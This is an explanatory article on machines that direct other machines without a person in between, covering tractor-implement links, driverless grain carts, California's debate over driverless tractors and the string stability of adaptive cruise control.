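# Decentred automation: machines that direct other machines without a person in control

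## What does it mean for machines to run other machines?

Decentred automation is automation in which machines act on one another's signals or behaviour and no person handles the steps in between. A simple example is a hay baler that sets the speed of the tractor pulling it, which is sold by Massey Ferguson, a brand of the farm-machinery maker Agco. The baler packs hay into a large square bale in slices called flakes, and a sensor counts them. The tractor uses the count to speed up or slow down, keeping the number of flakes per bale at a target the farmer has chosen. Manitoba Co-operator's *Massey Ferguson balers now tell tractors how fast to go* reports that farmers usually want about 40 flakes in an eight-foot bale, and quotes a marketing manager for the brand as saying that the link "allows the implement to dictate what the tractor does". The driver is still in the cab but no longer has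 to adjust the tractor's speed to suit the baler.

The phrase "decentred automation" has no settled technical definition. Researchers have studied much the same subject under other names, including socio-technical systems, cyber-physical social systems and human-machine networks. The useful test is whether one machine's output reaches the next without going through a person. If it does, the machines form a chain, meaning two or more automated machines linked so that what one does changes what the next does. If a person reads the output and sets the next machine accordingly, the arrangement is ordinary automation, however advanced the machines are. "Decentred" is easy to confuse with "decentralised", which engineers use for systems that have no central controller. A single computer that runs a whole warehouse of robots is highly centralised but still decentred, because no person stands between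 the computer and the robots.

The ordinary idea of automation doesn't require a person to be present. In *Automation*, Sheridan describes it broadly as everything that machines and computers can do for people faster, more accurately and more efficiently than people could do directly. In *History and future of human-automation interaction*, Janssen, Donker and colleagues quote an encyclopedia entry on which automation generally implies "the integration of machines into a self-governing system". That definition already involves several machines, but most of the research that followed involved only one.

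### Command, messages and mutual reaction

Machines can affect one another by giving commands, exchanging messages, or sensing and reacting to each other. The difference matters to anyone who later has to find out what went wrong.

The baler and tractor show command, in which one machine issues an instruction and the other carries it out. In a quick-reference guide for operators, John Deere (2014) describes a round baler that commands the tractor to slow down and stop once the bale reaches a preset diameter. The baler then wraps the bale and commands the tractor to open the rear gate. If the baler plugs with hay, it can also command the tractor to switch off the shaft that powers the baler. Each instruction has a sender, a receiver and content, so a technician can in principle record it and read it back.

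Machines can also coordinate by exchanging messages, with none in charge. Følstad, Engen and colleagues, in *Automation in Human-Machine Networks*, interviewed researchers who were developing decision support for air traffic management at airports. Operators there work in sequence, and a choice that looks good early on can force worse choices on the operators who come later. These researchers wanted systems at different locations to negotiate detailed schedules automatically, which would free the operators for longer-term decisions. In such a negotiation, one airport's system might propose a landing slot, and another's might accept it or propose a different one. This was the aim of a research project, and the system was not yet in service.

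In mutual reaction, machines respond to each other without a communication channel. Two driverless cars from rival companies may meet on a narrow street with no link between them, each relying only on its own sensors to detect the other. Similarly, an online shop's pricing program reads a rival's public price and changes its own, and the rival's program does the same. An investigator looking for an agreement between the two programs would find no messages. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on groups of people and machines, reports simulations in which learning programs arrived at anti-competitive prices without communicating. It adds that studies of petrol markets and online retail support the finding.

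### Loops, and where the person stands

Under most of these arrangements lies feedback control. A controller measures something, compares it with a target and acts to shrink the difference, as a thermostat does with temperature. For the baler, the simplest textbook version would be:

change in speed = K × (flakes counted − flakes wanted)

Suppose the farmer wants 40 flakes per bale and the last bale has 36. An eight-foot bale is 96 inches long, so those flakes averaged about 2.7 inches thick instead of 2.4. If K, the strength of the correction, is 0.2 km/h per flake, the tractor slows by 0.8 km/h. Less hay then reaches the baler at a time, so the next flakes are thinner. If K is too large, the tractor overshoots and surges back and forth, and if K is too small, the correction comes late. Commercial controllers are more elaborate but do the same job. The baler's control loop is unusual because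 it runs through two machines, with the baler measuring the flakes and the tractor adjusting its speed.

A person can govern a loop like this from outside it. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which the person sets goals and limits and a computer does the continuous measuring and correcting. The term comes from the workplace, where a manager gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions. The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes if necessary, and learns for the next round. For example, the tractor maker Fendt offers a loading wagon that sets its tractor's speed between 0 and 25 km/h, depending on how heavily the crop loads the wagon's pick-up. The driver can set a maximum speed, and the machines control the speed below that limit.

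Supervisory control assumes a hierarchy in which a person instructs a computer, the computer instructs many smaller controllers, and reports travel back up. A signal from a baler to a tractor passes between machines at the same level, and the supervisor may notice only its effect.

A person is commonly described as in, on or out of the loop. A person in the loop must approve each action, a person on the loop watches and may intervene, and a person out of the loop does neither while the system runs. John Deere's baler has settings for the first two. In pause mode, which the company suggests for hilly ground, the gate stays shut until the operator releases it, so the operator is in the loop for that action. In normal mode the gate opens by itself and the operator is on the loop. The operator must steer throughout, and can cancel the automation in any of five ways, such as pressing the automation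 button or disengaging the power shaft. Each is an override, an action that cancels what a machine was about to do. The company's guide also lists a shut gate among the conditions for automation to run. This requirement is an interlock, a link that prevents one machine from acting unless another is in a stated condition.

*A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration* (Simmler and Frischknecht, 2020) reviews the many scales researchers have built, from fully manual to fully automated work. At the automated end, the operator is "completely out of the loop". The owner of a pricing program that runs overnight is in roughly that position.

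### Four functions and one operator

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, which a single scale from manual to automatic doesn't show. A hospital monitor, for example, may collect and plot a patient's readings automatically but leave the diagnosis and the dose to the anaesthetist. They argue that designers should choose what to automate carefully, because automation changes what people do as well as reducing their work.

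In the hayfield, the model correctly classifies all four functions as automatic for speed. For steering on John Deere's machine, it correctly leaves the decision and the action to the person. The pair is interesting because the baler supplies the information and the tractor carries out the action, and two different companies may have built them, but the model has no place to record this. It also doesn't cover cases in which one machine's action becomes the information that another machine acquires. For example, two rival pricing programs would each score high on all four functions, and their scores would be the same whether prices held steady or rose without limit.

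This is hardly a fault in the model, which was meant to help designers decide which functions of a system to automate and how far. But later work has often framed automation the same way. Simmler and Frischknecht add a second axis for technical autonomy, meaning the freedom a machine has in completing its task. They observe that self-driving cars connected to other agents form an open system of many agents, but treat this connection as a feature of the one car under study. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) wrote in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that much of the literature concerns a single human and a single intelligent system.

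### From the operator to the network

Designers took from aviation the principle of human-centred automation, in which a single operator, the pilot, stays in command and the machine assists. Grote, Weyer and Stanton (2014), in *Beyond human-centred automation*, an editorial in the journal *Ergonomics*, shifted the focus to multi-layered networks of many people and many machines. On a commercial flight, for example, the autopilot, the airline's planners, the controllers on the ground and the systems aboard nearby aircraft all shape one flight path, so deciding how far to automate the cockpit settles only part of who controls the flight. The psychologist Hancock goes further and questions whether people need to be at the centre at all.

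Tsvetkova and colleagues argue that the collective outcomes of such networks cannot be deduced from the behaviour of the people or of the machines alone. Two invented pricing rules show how this can happen even with no people involved. Seller A's program always charges 1 per cent less than seller B. Seller B has better reviews, so its program always charges 20 per cent more than seller A. Both rules are sensible, and either would settle on a price at once if the rival's price were fixed. When the two programs respond to each other, every full round multiplies the prices by 0.99 × 1.20, or about 1.19, so a book that started at 20 dollars costs about 112 dollars after ten rounds. If seller B's premium were half a per cent, the prices would drift down instead. An engineer who inspected only one of the programs could not predict either result.

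People complicate matters further because they treat machines differently from how they treat one another. Tsvetkova and colleagues note that merely suspecting a machine is present can change how people behave. Mixing people and machines can also help. In one experiment, software agents that acted with a little randomness helped groups of people coordinate sooner. When Wikipedia's main anti-vandalism program went down, a variety of other programs and human editors doing similar work still repaired the damage, though more slowly.

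Wikipedia also shows how hard it can be to interpret what machines do to each other. Programs there have undone one another's edits over long periods. Yasseri and colleagues cite this as an example of persistent conflict between software agents, but Tsvetkova and colleagues, including Yasseri, had earlier described most of it as routine maintenance or a reflection of disputes between the programs' human owners. A supervisor with a few seconds to look at a screen will not interpret such behaviour better than specialists who have studied the edits for years and described them in both ways.

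Most of this evidence comes from markets and websites. Tsvetkova and colleagues chose examples to illustrate their argument rather than searching the literature systematically, and they left out electricity grids and traffic that mixes human and automated drivers. Their argument is a good reason to study whole chains of machines on farms, on roads and in operating theatres, but estimating how often those chains go wrong requires evidence from those settings.

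### What oversight assumes

Oversight of a machine usually assumes a person who sees the action, understands it, can stop it in time and answers for it. The driver of an ordinary tractor meets all four conditions. A chain of machines can remove each of them, though not every chain does. The operator of John Deere's system still has a seat, a view of the field and five ways to cancel. The owner of a pricing program that runs while they are asleep is still responsible for what it does, but meets none of the other three conditions.

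Seeing what happened is harder because the decisive event may be a signal on a cable between two machines or, in mutual reaction, there may be no signal at all. A driver who feels the tractor slow down has to guess at the cause, which might be a thick patch of hay or a faulty sensor. Understanding is also harder. Simmler and Frischknecht point out that a machine's autonomy affects how well people can explain, trace and predict what it does, and in a chain the cause may lie in a second machine that the supervisor has never operated.

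Tsvetkova and colleagues warn that people may not act fast enough to correct machines' errors, and that sudden instability can result. When a person does stop one machine, the others respond to that too. For example, if a car brakes on a supervisor's order, the automated cars behind it have to react.

Responsibility is the least settled of the four. AEF, the industry body that certifies links between tractors and implements, states in *The implement controls the tractor (TIM)* that manufacturers alone are responsible for the safety of their products. It also wants the links to work across brands, so a farmer may own a tractor from one company and a baler from another. Each company is then answerable for its own machine, but nobody is clearly answerable for what the two do together. Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, describe responsible action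 as something people and machines produce together. That may well be how the work gets done, but an injured person still needs someone to hold to account.

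## How do farm machines direct one another, and who watches them?

Tractors have long sent commands to implements, the tools they pull or carry. A link that farm-machinery makers call Tractor Implement Management (TIM) also lets implements send commands to tractors, so a baler can slow down the tractor pulling it. According to AEF's *Tractor Implement Management (TIM)*, an implement can control, for example, the tractor's forward speed and its remote valves, which send pressurised oil to the implement's hydraulic parts. On suitably equipped tractors, the implement can also control the steering, the hitch that raises and lowers it, and the power take-off, the rotating shaft that drives the implement's moving parts.

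### From the cable to the first command

TIM messages travel over ISOBUS, the trade name for ISO 11783, an international standard for exchanging data between tractors and implements. The machines share one data cable, called a bus, and every device on it receives every message. When a farmer plugs in an implement, it claims an address on the bus and uploads its controls to the screen in the cab. Each message has a number identifying the type of data it carries, followed by up to eight bytes of that data. In one type of message, two of those bytes give the tilt of the rear hitch in steps of 0.002 degrees. Because every maker uses the same numbers and scales, one company's tractor can read data from another company's baler.

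A tractor that acted on any speed command arriving by cable would be dangerous, so TIM adds a proof of identity. The manufacturer first applies to AEF for a development certificate, a digital file that lets engineers try out the link while the product is unfinished. A laboratory then runs AEF's conformance test to check that the product follows the standard and AEF's own guidelines. A second certification, which either the laboratory or the manufacturer can carry out, covers the finished product with its final software and a production certificate installed.

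When a tractor and an implement first connect on the farm, they check that each other's certificates are valid and then exchange a secret key that both keep. They check the key again whenever the farmer starts the combination. If the check succeeds, the farmer can switch TIM on and the implement can control the tractor. If it fails, the driver has to control the tractor by hand.

These checks establish that a command comes from an approved machine, but not that the command is a good one. If a baler's faulty sensor counts 44 flakes of hay when there are 40, the tractor will speed up when it should hold steady, even though both machines' certificates are valid.

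The conformance test examines each product against the standard, so a particular tractor and baler may not be tried together until a farmer connects them in the field. This approach is sensible because it reduces the number of tests. Ten tractor models and ten balers make 100 possible pairs, but the laboratories need to test only 20 products. AEF leaves safety to the manufacturers, has them sign a declaration to that effect, and limits its own role to providing a framework for compatibility. The European Union's Machinery Regulation also places safety duties on manufacturers.

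### A grain cart with no driver

A baler is hitched to a tractor with a driver in it, but a grain cart travels alongside a combine harvester with no hitch between them. The combine cuts and threshes the crop and stores the grain in a tank, which fills quickly. To avoid stopping, farmers usually have a second driver pull the cart with a tractor while the combine unloads into it on the move. A driverless grain cart removes the need for that second driver.

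In the driverless version, the combine driver uses a tablet to mark the field's boundary, any obstacles and a staging area, where the tractor and cart wait. When the combine's tank is nearly full, the driver calls the cart. The tractor plans a route, usually over ground that the combine has already cut, then pulls alongside the combine and matches its speed while the grain pours into the cart. When the driver releases it, the tractor takes the cart back to the staging area. The *Amended Petition Decision* (2019) of California's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board describes such a machine, with a worker at the staging area who unloads the grain for transport.

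Matching speed is the delicate part, because the spout has to stay over the cart. In its simplest form the rule would be:

tractor speed = combine speed + K × (distance behind the right position)

Suppose the combine is moving at 6 km/h, the tractor is one metre too far back, and K is 0.5 km/h per metre. The tractor speeds up to 6.5 km/h and closes half the gap in about five seconds, slowing as it catches up. The formula has to include the combine's speed. If the tractor corrected for distance alone, it would settle 12 metres too far back, where the correction reaches 6 km/h, and the grain would fall on the ground. The tractor therefore needs continuous data from the combine, and a fallback if the radio link fails, such as slowing to a stop clear of the combine's path.

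The combine driver still decides where and how fast to harvest, when to call the cart, when to start and stop unloading, and when to send the cart away. The driver is therefore in the loop for each trip but only on the loop for the cart's driving, which they must supervise while operating the combine.

John Deere has automated some of the remaining judgement. In its unloading system, a camera on the combine tracks the cart and how the grain is piling up inside. The combine sends the tractor "nudge" commands, which move it slightly forward or back so that the cart fills evenly. A tractor driver may still be present to bring the cart into range, but the combine controls where the tractor goes during unloading. Previously the two drivers coordinated these small corrections by hand signals or radio, which took much of their attention and kept them both looking at the same thing.

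### Tillage, spraying and the person with the screen

Tillage, or loosening soil before planting, is an easier job to leave to a machine because the field is usually empty and the tractor doesn't have to keep pace with anything. In January 2022 John Deere presented a tractor that could pull a plough with nobody in the cab, using six pairs of cameras to detect obstacles. The farmer drives it to the field, climbs out and starts it from a phone. In January 2025 the company introduced a second-generation kit with 16 cameras for its large tillage tractors. If the cameras detect something the software can't classify as safe, the tractor stops and a person looks at the images before it continues. This is remote assistance, because the person judges the images while the tractor still does its own steering.

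Farmers who own several brands get less from these systems than they do from TIM. Power Progress quotes Abel, who is working on common rules through AEF, as saying that companies are "working in isolation with their own equipment". The aim is for a tractor from one maker, an implement from another and planning software from a third to work together without a driver. Abel says there is "a long ways to go". Such a combination will involve more companies than the baler and tractor do, and no driver will be there to notice when its parts conflict.

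The industry already classifies machines partly by who watches them. *Levels of Autonomy for Non-Road Equipment* (2025), published by the Association of Equipment Manufacturers, a North American trade group, sets out a scale from manual operation to full autonomy. Towards the middle of the scale, an operator actively supervises automated functions from "on- or off-board". This treats an operator in the cab and a remote operator as equivalent. They may be equivalent for planning a day's work, but the operator in the cab can feel a wheel slip or smell a hot bearing, while the remote operator has only what the sensors transmit.

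GUSS Automation, a Californian company, makes driverless sprayers that travel between rows of orchard trees, and advertises that one person can monitor up to eight of them. That person typically sits in a pickup truck near the orchard with a laptop showing where each sprayer is and whether it has stopped. The sprayers don't direct one another the way a combine directs a cart, but they share a supervisor, so when one needs help, the supervisor has less attention for the other seven. The company's figure is the number of sprayers the system allows one person to monitor, and it isn't evidence that one person can handle several problems at once.

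Spraying also has an advantage over most farm work because the machine seldom has to deal with people. Pesticides are harmful, so farms keep other workers out of the rows during treatment. Picking, pruning and weeding bring crews into the rows, and California has argued for years about those crews.

### California's operator at the controls

California requires every self-propelled farm machine moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls", as quoted in Precision Farming Dealer's *Monarch Tractor's Petition for Updated Autonomous Tractor Regulations Denied*. Hampton dates the rule to 1977 in *California to Revisit Ban on Driverless Tractors*. The state's workplace-safety division, Cal/OSHA, enforces the rule, and the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board can change it.

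The farm-policy news service Agri-Pulse has described the rule as a measure against rollovers and against drivers jumping off moving machines. But Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA official defends driverless tractor ban before stepping down* traces it to tomato harvesters that steered themselves along furrows with no driver. The two accounts are compatible, since a driver can climb down from a moving machine if it follows the furrow by itself. The second account weakens an argument the rule's critics often make, that the people who wrote it could not have had driverless machines in mind. They seem to have had such machines in mind, though the ones they knew could not detect a person in the way.

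AEM asked the board in November 2018 to let operators control automated equipment remotely if farms followed the manufacturers' instructions. The division visited two sites that used similar technology and recommended refusal because there was very little safety data. The board's own staff thought the subject deserved an advisory committee, which could consider hacking, protection for people working nearby and whether safety features would work in real conditions. The board refused the petition in May 2019.

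Monarch Tractor, a Californian maker of electric tractors, tried again in December 2021 with a much more detailed proposal. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Proposed Petition Decision* describes it. A new model would first run for up to 500 hours or a year with an operator aboard, then for another 500 hours, across all four seasons, with nobody aboard but with a remote operator on site who received an alert whenever the tractor detected an obstacle. The model could advance only if there had been no accidents, injuries or close calls. Each tractor would have emergency stop buttons on its sides and rear, and would have to stop completely before anyone came within seven feet.

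To comply with the seven-foot rule, a tractor's sensors have to detect people from much farther than seven feet away. Suppose a tractor is travelling at 8 km/h, takes half a second to react, and brakes at two metres per second squared. It needs about 2.3 metres and 1.6 seconds to stop. A person walking towards it covers another 2.3 metres in that time. To stop with seven feet still between them, the tractor has to detect the person from about 6.7 metres, or 22 feet, even through dust, leaves and low sun. Cal/OSHA's engineers had no agreed benchmark for this. The international standard for automated farm machines at the time, ISO 18497:2018, gave general principles but no figures, so complying with it did not settle whether a machine could detect people from far enough away.

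The test hours would also have been weak evidence of safety. If a machine runs for n hours without an incident, a common statistical rule puts the true rate below 3/n per hour with 95 per cent confidence. After 1,000 hours, that limit is three incidents per 1,000 hours, or six a year for a tractor that works 2,000 hours. A perfect record would therefore not have ruled out a rate of injury that no farm would accept. Monarch's inclusion of close calls helps, because they happen more often than injuries and so provide more evidence in the same number of hours. But a single close call would have blocked the model's progress, so the proposal would also have penalised companies for recording one.

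Cal/OSHA concluded that there were too few data to show that the tractor was as safe as one with a human operator. Board staff again wanted a committee. The board refused the petition by four votes to three on 16 June 2022. It directed its staff to follow a trial that Cal/OSHA had already allowed Monarch to conduct under a temporary experimental variance, which is permission to depart from a rule to test something.

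### A trial without workers

Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California* reports that several board members complained that the trial had left out farmworker unions and other labour advocates. The board's chair, David Thomas, who led a construction union, said that workers who could lose their jobs at an employer's whim were "not going to say anything". That is a serious problem for any system that relies on people to report near misses. The trial stretched from one year to five but produced no data on safety around workers, because no workers were in the fields when the tractors drove themselves.

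Agri-Pulse's *Driverless tractors stoke fear mongering at Cal/OSHA* lists specific worries that board members passed on from labour: a tractor might lose its connection and crush someone, a sensor might break, hackers might take over, eight tractors might stop at once for no known reason, or the operator might need the toilet. Most of these are ordinary engineering questions, although the headline reflects the industry's view that they were fear mongering. Eight tractors stopping together would be a common-cause failure, in which a single event disables many machines. The operator's break would leave the machines unwatched in any arrangement that depends on one person watching.

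Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board to reconsider driverless tractor ban* reports that in August 2024 Cal/OSHA sent the board a memo dropping its opposition to autonomous vehicles in agriculture. Under the memo, however, farms could use driverless machines only where no workers were in the "zone of danger", which in practice meant empty fields. This restriction had the same weakness as the trial, because a machine that runs only in empty fields can gather thousands of hours of experience without providing any evidence about how it behaves near people.

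The board set up an advisory committee that November, a few months after Governor Gavin Newsom appointed a new chair, Joseph Alioto. At the committee's first meeting, Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers described the growers' difficulty. Agri-Pulse's *California weighs benefit of standards, proxy data in autonomous agriculture* quotes him on the need to collect data under the existing law in order to update it.

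The committee found almost no figures on injuries from autonomous tractors in California or abroad, largely because accident reports don't distinguish them from ordinary tractors. The absence of recorded injuries in other states is therefore poor evidence either way about whether the machines are safe.

John Shutske, an engineering professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said in *Autonomous Agricultural Tractors AC Shutske presentation* that counting the hours a machine has run is only a start. Regulators also need to know what the machine encountered in those hours, how its safety functions responded, and in what conditions the close calls occurred. Shutske suggested pooling anonymous records by task and sensor type, such as all tractors that use laser sensors for tillage. A hundred encounters with people at dusk would then count for more than a thousand hours in an empty field,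 and no company would have to expose its own failures.

### Four options and no decision

Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* describes four options that the board's staff set out in a 2025 report, after three meetings that included a field demonstration in Salinas. One would allow only light, slow, low-powered machines in fields where people are working. Another, modeled on California's rules for driverless cars, would require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing. A third would require Cal/OSHA to approve each type of machine before it went on sale, and companies to report accidents and near misses promptly. The last would make no new rule and leave companies to apply for individual variances, which were already available but which only Monarch had obtained.

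Farm groups attacked the report as too cautious. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau called the ban "an absurd situation", because it covers farms but not the parks and roadsides where similar machines already run without a rider. Little doubted that anyone would invest under such uncertain rules, and argued that Cal/OSHA's backlog was too large for it to approve each machine in reasonable time. Miiller wanted farms to be allowed to use the machines for an interim period while the state collected its own data. Connie Bowen, an investor in farm technology, said that young companies raise money on 18-month timelines and would fail if permits took a year or more. Agtonomy, which makes a driverless platform and had applied for its own variance, preferred the option of making no new rule.

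The farm groups also argued that autonomous tractors are safer, because a driver who isn't on the tractor can't be crushed when it rolls over and doesn't breathe in the spray. Larry Jacobs, who grows organic vegetables on the Central Coast, told the board that autonomous tractors had reduced "back-breaking work" and that the staff loved them. The safety argument is strong for drivers, but the unions were mainly asking about the people who are still on the ground. Removing the driver may prevent one kind of injury and still leave a picker in the next row exposed to another. Comparing the two risks requires evidence from fields with pickers in them.

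Rob Carrion of the Operating Engineers union, who served on the committee, asked for more information on incidents and near misses before any decision. Shutske and other safety specialists proposed design standards, recorders that store near misses, clear boundaries, warnings for workers, and a final performance review for models that would operate near people. Agtonomy's Bucher says that farms in other states have not needed less human labour after adopting its machines, according to Western Livestock Journal's *Farm groups seek new autonomous tractor regulation*. The claim needs independent support because Agtonomy sells the machines and the same article mentions labour savings.

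The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board was probably not due to vote on the committee's recommendation on 20 November 2025. Its *November 2025 Agenda* (2025) lists the matter only as a committee update, among the routine reports, and Agri-Pulse reports that Alioto called the staff report purely informational and said that no decision would come soon. AEM, the manufacturers' association, presented the meeting to its members as a reprieve. Its *California Advocacy* (2025) says that the board "declined to vote" on the recommendation and sent the committee back to find a faster route, after AEM had warned that approvals modelled on those for cars could take close to a decade.

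Little happened in public for most of the following year. According to California Farm Bureau's *Agricultural Technology* (2026), the Farm Bureau and the manufacturers took their case to the governor's office and legislative leaders. In August, The Mendocino Voice (2026) checked every board agenda since January and found no item on autonomous equipment. It also reported that Cal/OSHA staff had drafted regulatory options but had not released the document, and that the state had not begun formal rulemaking.

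The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board then scheduled an online stakeholder meeting for 1 December 2026. Its *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* lists this as a "1st Meeting", although the earlier committee had already met three times, and lists the sections of the code to be discussed as undecided. As of 5 December, no outcome had been announced and the 1977 rule remained in force.

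## What happens when automated vehicles meet one another?

A combine and its grain cart are designed to work together, but vehicles on a public road meet by chance, and their makers may never have tested them together. The most common meeting is one car following another along a lane, which is also the kind researchers have measured most carefully. Many drivers now use adaptive cruise control for this. It holds a speed the driver chooses and slows the car when its sensors detect slower traffic ahead. Several such cars in a row form a chain, each reacting to the car ahead, although they exchange no messages.

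### How a small slowdown grows

Suppose the first car in a line slows for a moment and then recovers. The second car brakes slightly late, after the gap has shrunk, so it has to drop below the first car's speed to open the gap again. The third car then faces a larger drop in speed than the second car did. Engineers call a line of cars string stable if a disturbance doesn't grow as it passes from car to car.

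They measure this with the gain, which is the size of the speed change in one car divided by the size of the change in the car ahead. The gain depends on frequency, meaning how quickly the speed rises and falls. For a string-stable line:

gain ≤ 1 at every frequency

Amplifying disturbances at a single frequency is enough to make a line of cars unstable. A car might smooth out quick jolts very well and still amplify a swing in speed that takes 40 seconds, and slow swings are common in ordinary traffic.

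The growth compounds from car to car. With a gain of 1.1, if the driver at the front slows by 5 km/h, the tenth car behind slows by about 13 km/h and the twentieth by about 34. With a gain of 0.9, the twentieth car would slow by only 0.6 km/h, and its driver would probably not notice.

A car can cause this problem and still behave well in a test with one other car. In their review *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025) distinguish string stability from local stability. Local stability only requires a car to settle back to the right gap behind a leader at constant speed. In one simple model they describe, any positive time gap gives local stability, but string stability requires a time gap at least twice the car's relaxation time, which measures how long the car takes to adjust its speed. If the relaxation time is one second, the car has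 to stay at least two seconds behind the car ahead.

The review also explains why cruise control sets the gap in seconds rather than metres. Research in the 1990s showed that cars relying on their own sensors cannot keep a line stable if each tries to hold a fixed distance. A fixed time gap can work because the distance then grows with speed.

### Seven cars and a dip of 6 mph

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven models from two manufacturers, all from the 2018 model year. In the first set of tests, a lead car followed a planned series of speeds and the test car followed with its cruise control on. The team recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving. Since the manufacturers' software is secret, they fitted a simple rule to each car's behaviour:

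acceleration = k₁ × (gap − standstill gap − T × speed) + k₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

Here T is the time gap, and k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car corrects its distance and its speed. The fitted rule also included a sensor delay of up to about a second. Without the delay, Korbmacher and colleagues' general condition for string stability reduces to k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2. For the full-size sedan in the test, the left side is about 0.59 at the closest following setting. At the longest setting it rises only to 0.74, because the car leaves a longer gap but corrects more gently. Gunter and colleagues found all seven car models string unstable at both settings.

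Seven identical sedans then followed an automated test car in a line at 50 mph, each with its cruise control at the closest following setting. The lead car slowed to 44 mph. Each sedan braked harder than the one in front, and the 6 mph dip grew to 25 mph by the end of the line, an average increase of about 1.23 times per car. The last sedan's cruise control switched off when its speed fell below 25 mph, the lowest at which the system worked. Its driver therefore had to take over during the sharpest slowdown in the line, caused by a disturbance that had begun seven cars ahead.

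The result is strong evidence about that sedan at that setting. The evidence on longer lines of the other six models comes from simulation, in which some reached the point of switching off much sooner than others. One model could follow in lines of up to 15 cars without switching off. An unstable system doesn't amplify every disturbance. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study of a single electric car, found that moderately long lines of it could damp some disturbances.

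Other road tests from those years support the same conclusion. Korbmacher and colleagues describe one in which seven cars with cruise control and automatic lane-keeping travelled almost 500 km together on public roads. Lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable, and other drivers kept cutting in. Researchers also found instability when they tested ten cars at a Hungarian proving ground in 2021.

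The cars in these experiments are now old, and later software may be better, but Korbmacher and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the systems on sale were still not string stable. They attribute this to manufacturers' preference for a smooth, comfortable ride, which makes the cars slow to respond. Manufacturers have an incentive to favour comfort because the buyer enjoys it, while the wave affects people behind the car, who had no say in the purchase.

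### One car that calmed twenty others

An improvement can also pass backwards along the same chain of cars. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, put 21 cars on a circular track 260 metres around and told the drivers to follow the car ahead and close any gap that opened. Within about a minute and a half, a stop-and-go wave appeared with nothing on the track to cause it. The researchers then switched one car to automatic speed control. It held a steady speed near the average for all the cars, rather than chasing the car ahead, and slowed only when safety required.

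At the best target speed, 7.5 metres per second, the variation in speed fell by 80.8 per cent and fuel use by 42.5 per cent compared with when the wave was present. Hard braking almost disappeared, and 14.1 per cent more cars passed per hour. A wave formed again when the researchers raised the target to 8 metres per second, which was faster than the surrounding traffic, and also when they switched the controller off.

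In a second run, a trained person drove the car to the same plan, with an observer supplying the target speed, and the variation fell by about half. So much of the benefit came from steady driving, which automation made more exact. In a third run, the controller estimated the right speed by itself and cut the variation by 54.7 per cent, but slightly fewer cars got through. A single-lane ring is also an easier test than a motorway, where other drivers can move into the gap a steady car leaves.

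Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville as part of an experiment with 100 automated vehicles. A single vehicle in one of four lanes reduced the oscillations in the traffic, and the team measured the effect with a system that monitored every vehicle on the road. Korbmacher and colleagues report that a controller trained by trial and error also improved the flow when researchers tested it in a fleet of 100 vehicles.

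### Are people better at this?

On the ring, an automated vehicle removed a wave that human drivers had made. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) report nearly the opposite in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*. They analysed an experiment in the Chinese city of Hefei in which 25 people drove in a line, and found that small disturbances faded as they passed back along it. They then simulated a similar line under cruise control. Small changes in the leader's speed grew into six bands of slow traffic, and the simulated cars used 2.7 to 5 times as much fuel, depending on the scenario.

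One proposed explanation is that people don't keep a constant time gap. Above a certain speed, many drivers leave more room than that rule would give them. When the car ahead slows a little, this extra room shrinks first, so the driver doesn't have to brake sharply. In records from 22 production cruise-control systems, the gap grows in proportion to speed, with no extra room added at higher speeds.

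The comparison is uneven because it sets real drivers against a model of cruise control, based on values that Gunter's team had measured on much older cars. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that no large dataset exists on long lines of cars using cruise control in everyday traffic, so the fuel figures are best read as a warning about one kind of controller.

Crowding alone could explain why human drivers absorbed disturbances in one experiment but passed them on in the ring experiment. With 21 cars on 260 metres of track, drivers on the ring had only about seven metres between bumpers, and they had instructions to close any gap, so they had no room for the buffer that Zhou and colleagues describe. Other differences between the experiments may matter too.

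None of these experiments tested robotaxis, which are taxis with no driver aboard. Robotaxi software plans much further ahead than cruise control, and Zhou and colleagues limit their conclusions to cruise control. It is still an open question whether a line of robotaxis is string stable, and the answer matters more as fleets grow.

### What a radio message adds

A car's radar can detect braking only after the car ahead has begun to slow. With a direct radio link, the car ahead can send its acceleration, or the braking its controller has just commanded, before the gap has changed much. Engineers call this cooperative adaptive cruise control. The earlier warning removes much of the delay that makes a disturbance grow.

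Korbmacher and colleagues describe trials in 2010 that cut the time gap between cars to 0.6 seconds, from the 1.1 to 2.2 seconds usual with ordinary systems. At 108 km/h, cutting the gap from 1.1 seconds to 0.6 shortens it from 33 metres to 18. In 2014 researchers found that four cars were string unstable when they used only their own sensors, but stable when they also exchanged messages. Much of the benefit comes from messages sent by the car immediately ahead, so the cars in a line don't all need to communicate with each other.

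Later designs use information from more of the vehicles in the line. *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025) describes a four-vehicle platoon, or close convoy, in which each vehicle follows the two ahead of it. In simulation, the leader slowed suddenly ten seconds after setting off, and the platoon met the condition for string stability. A practical experiment followed the simulation.

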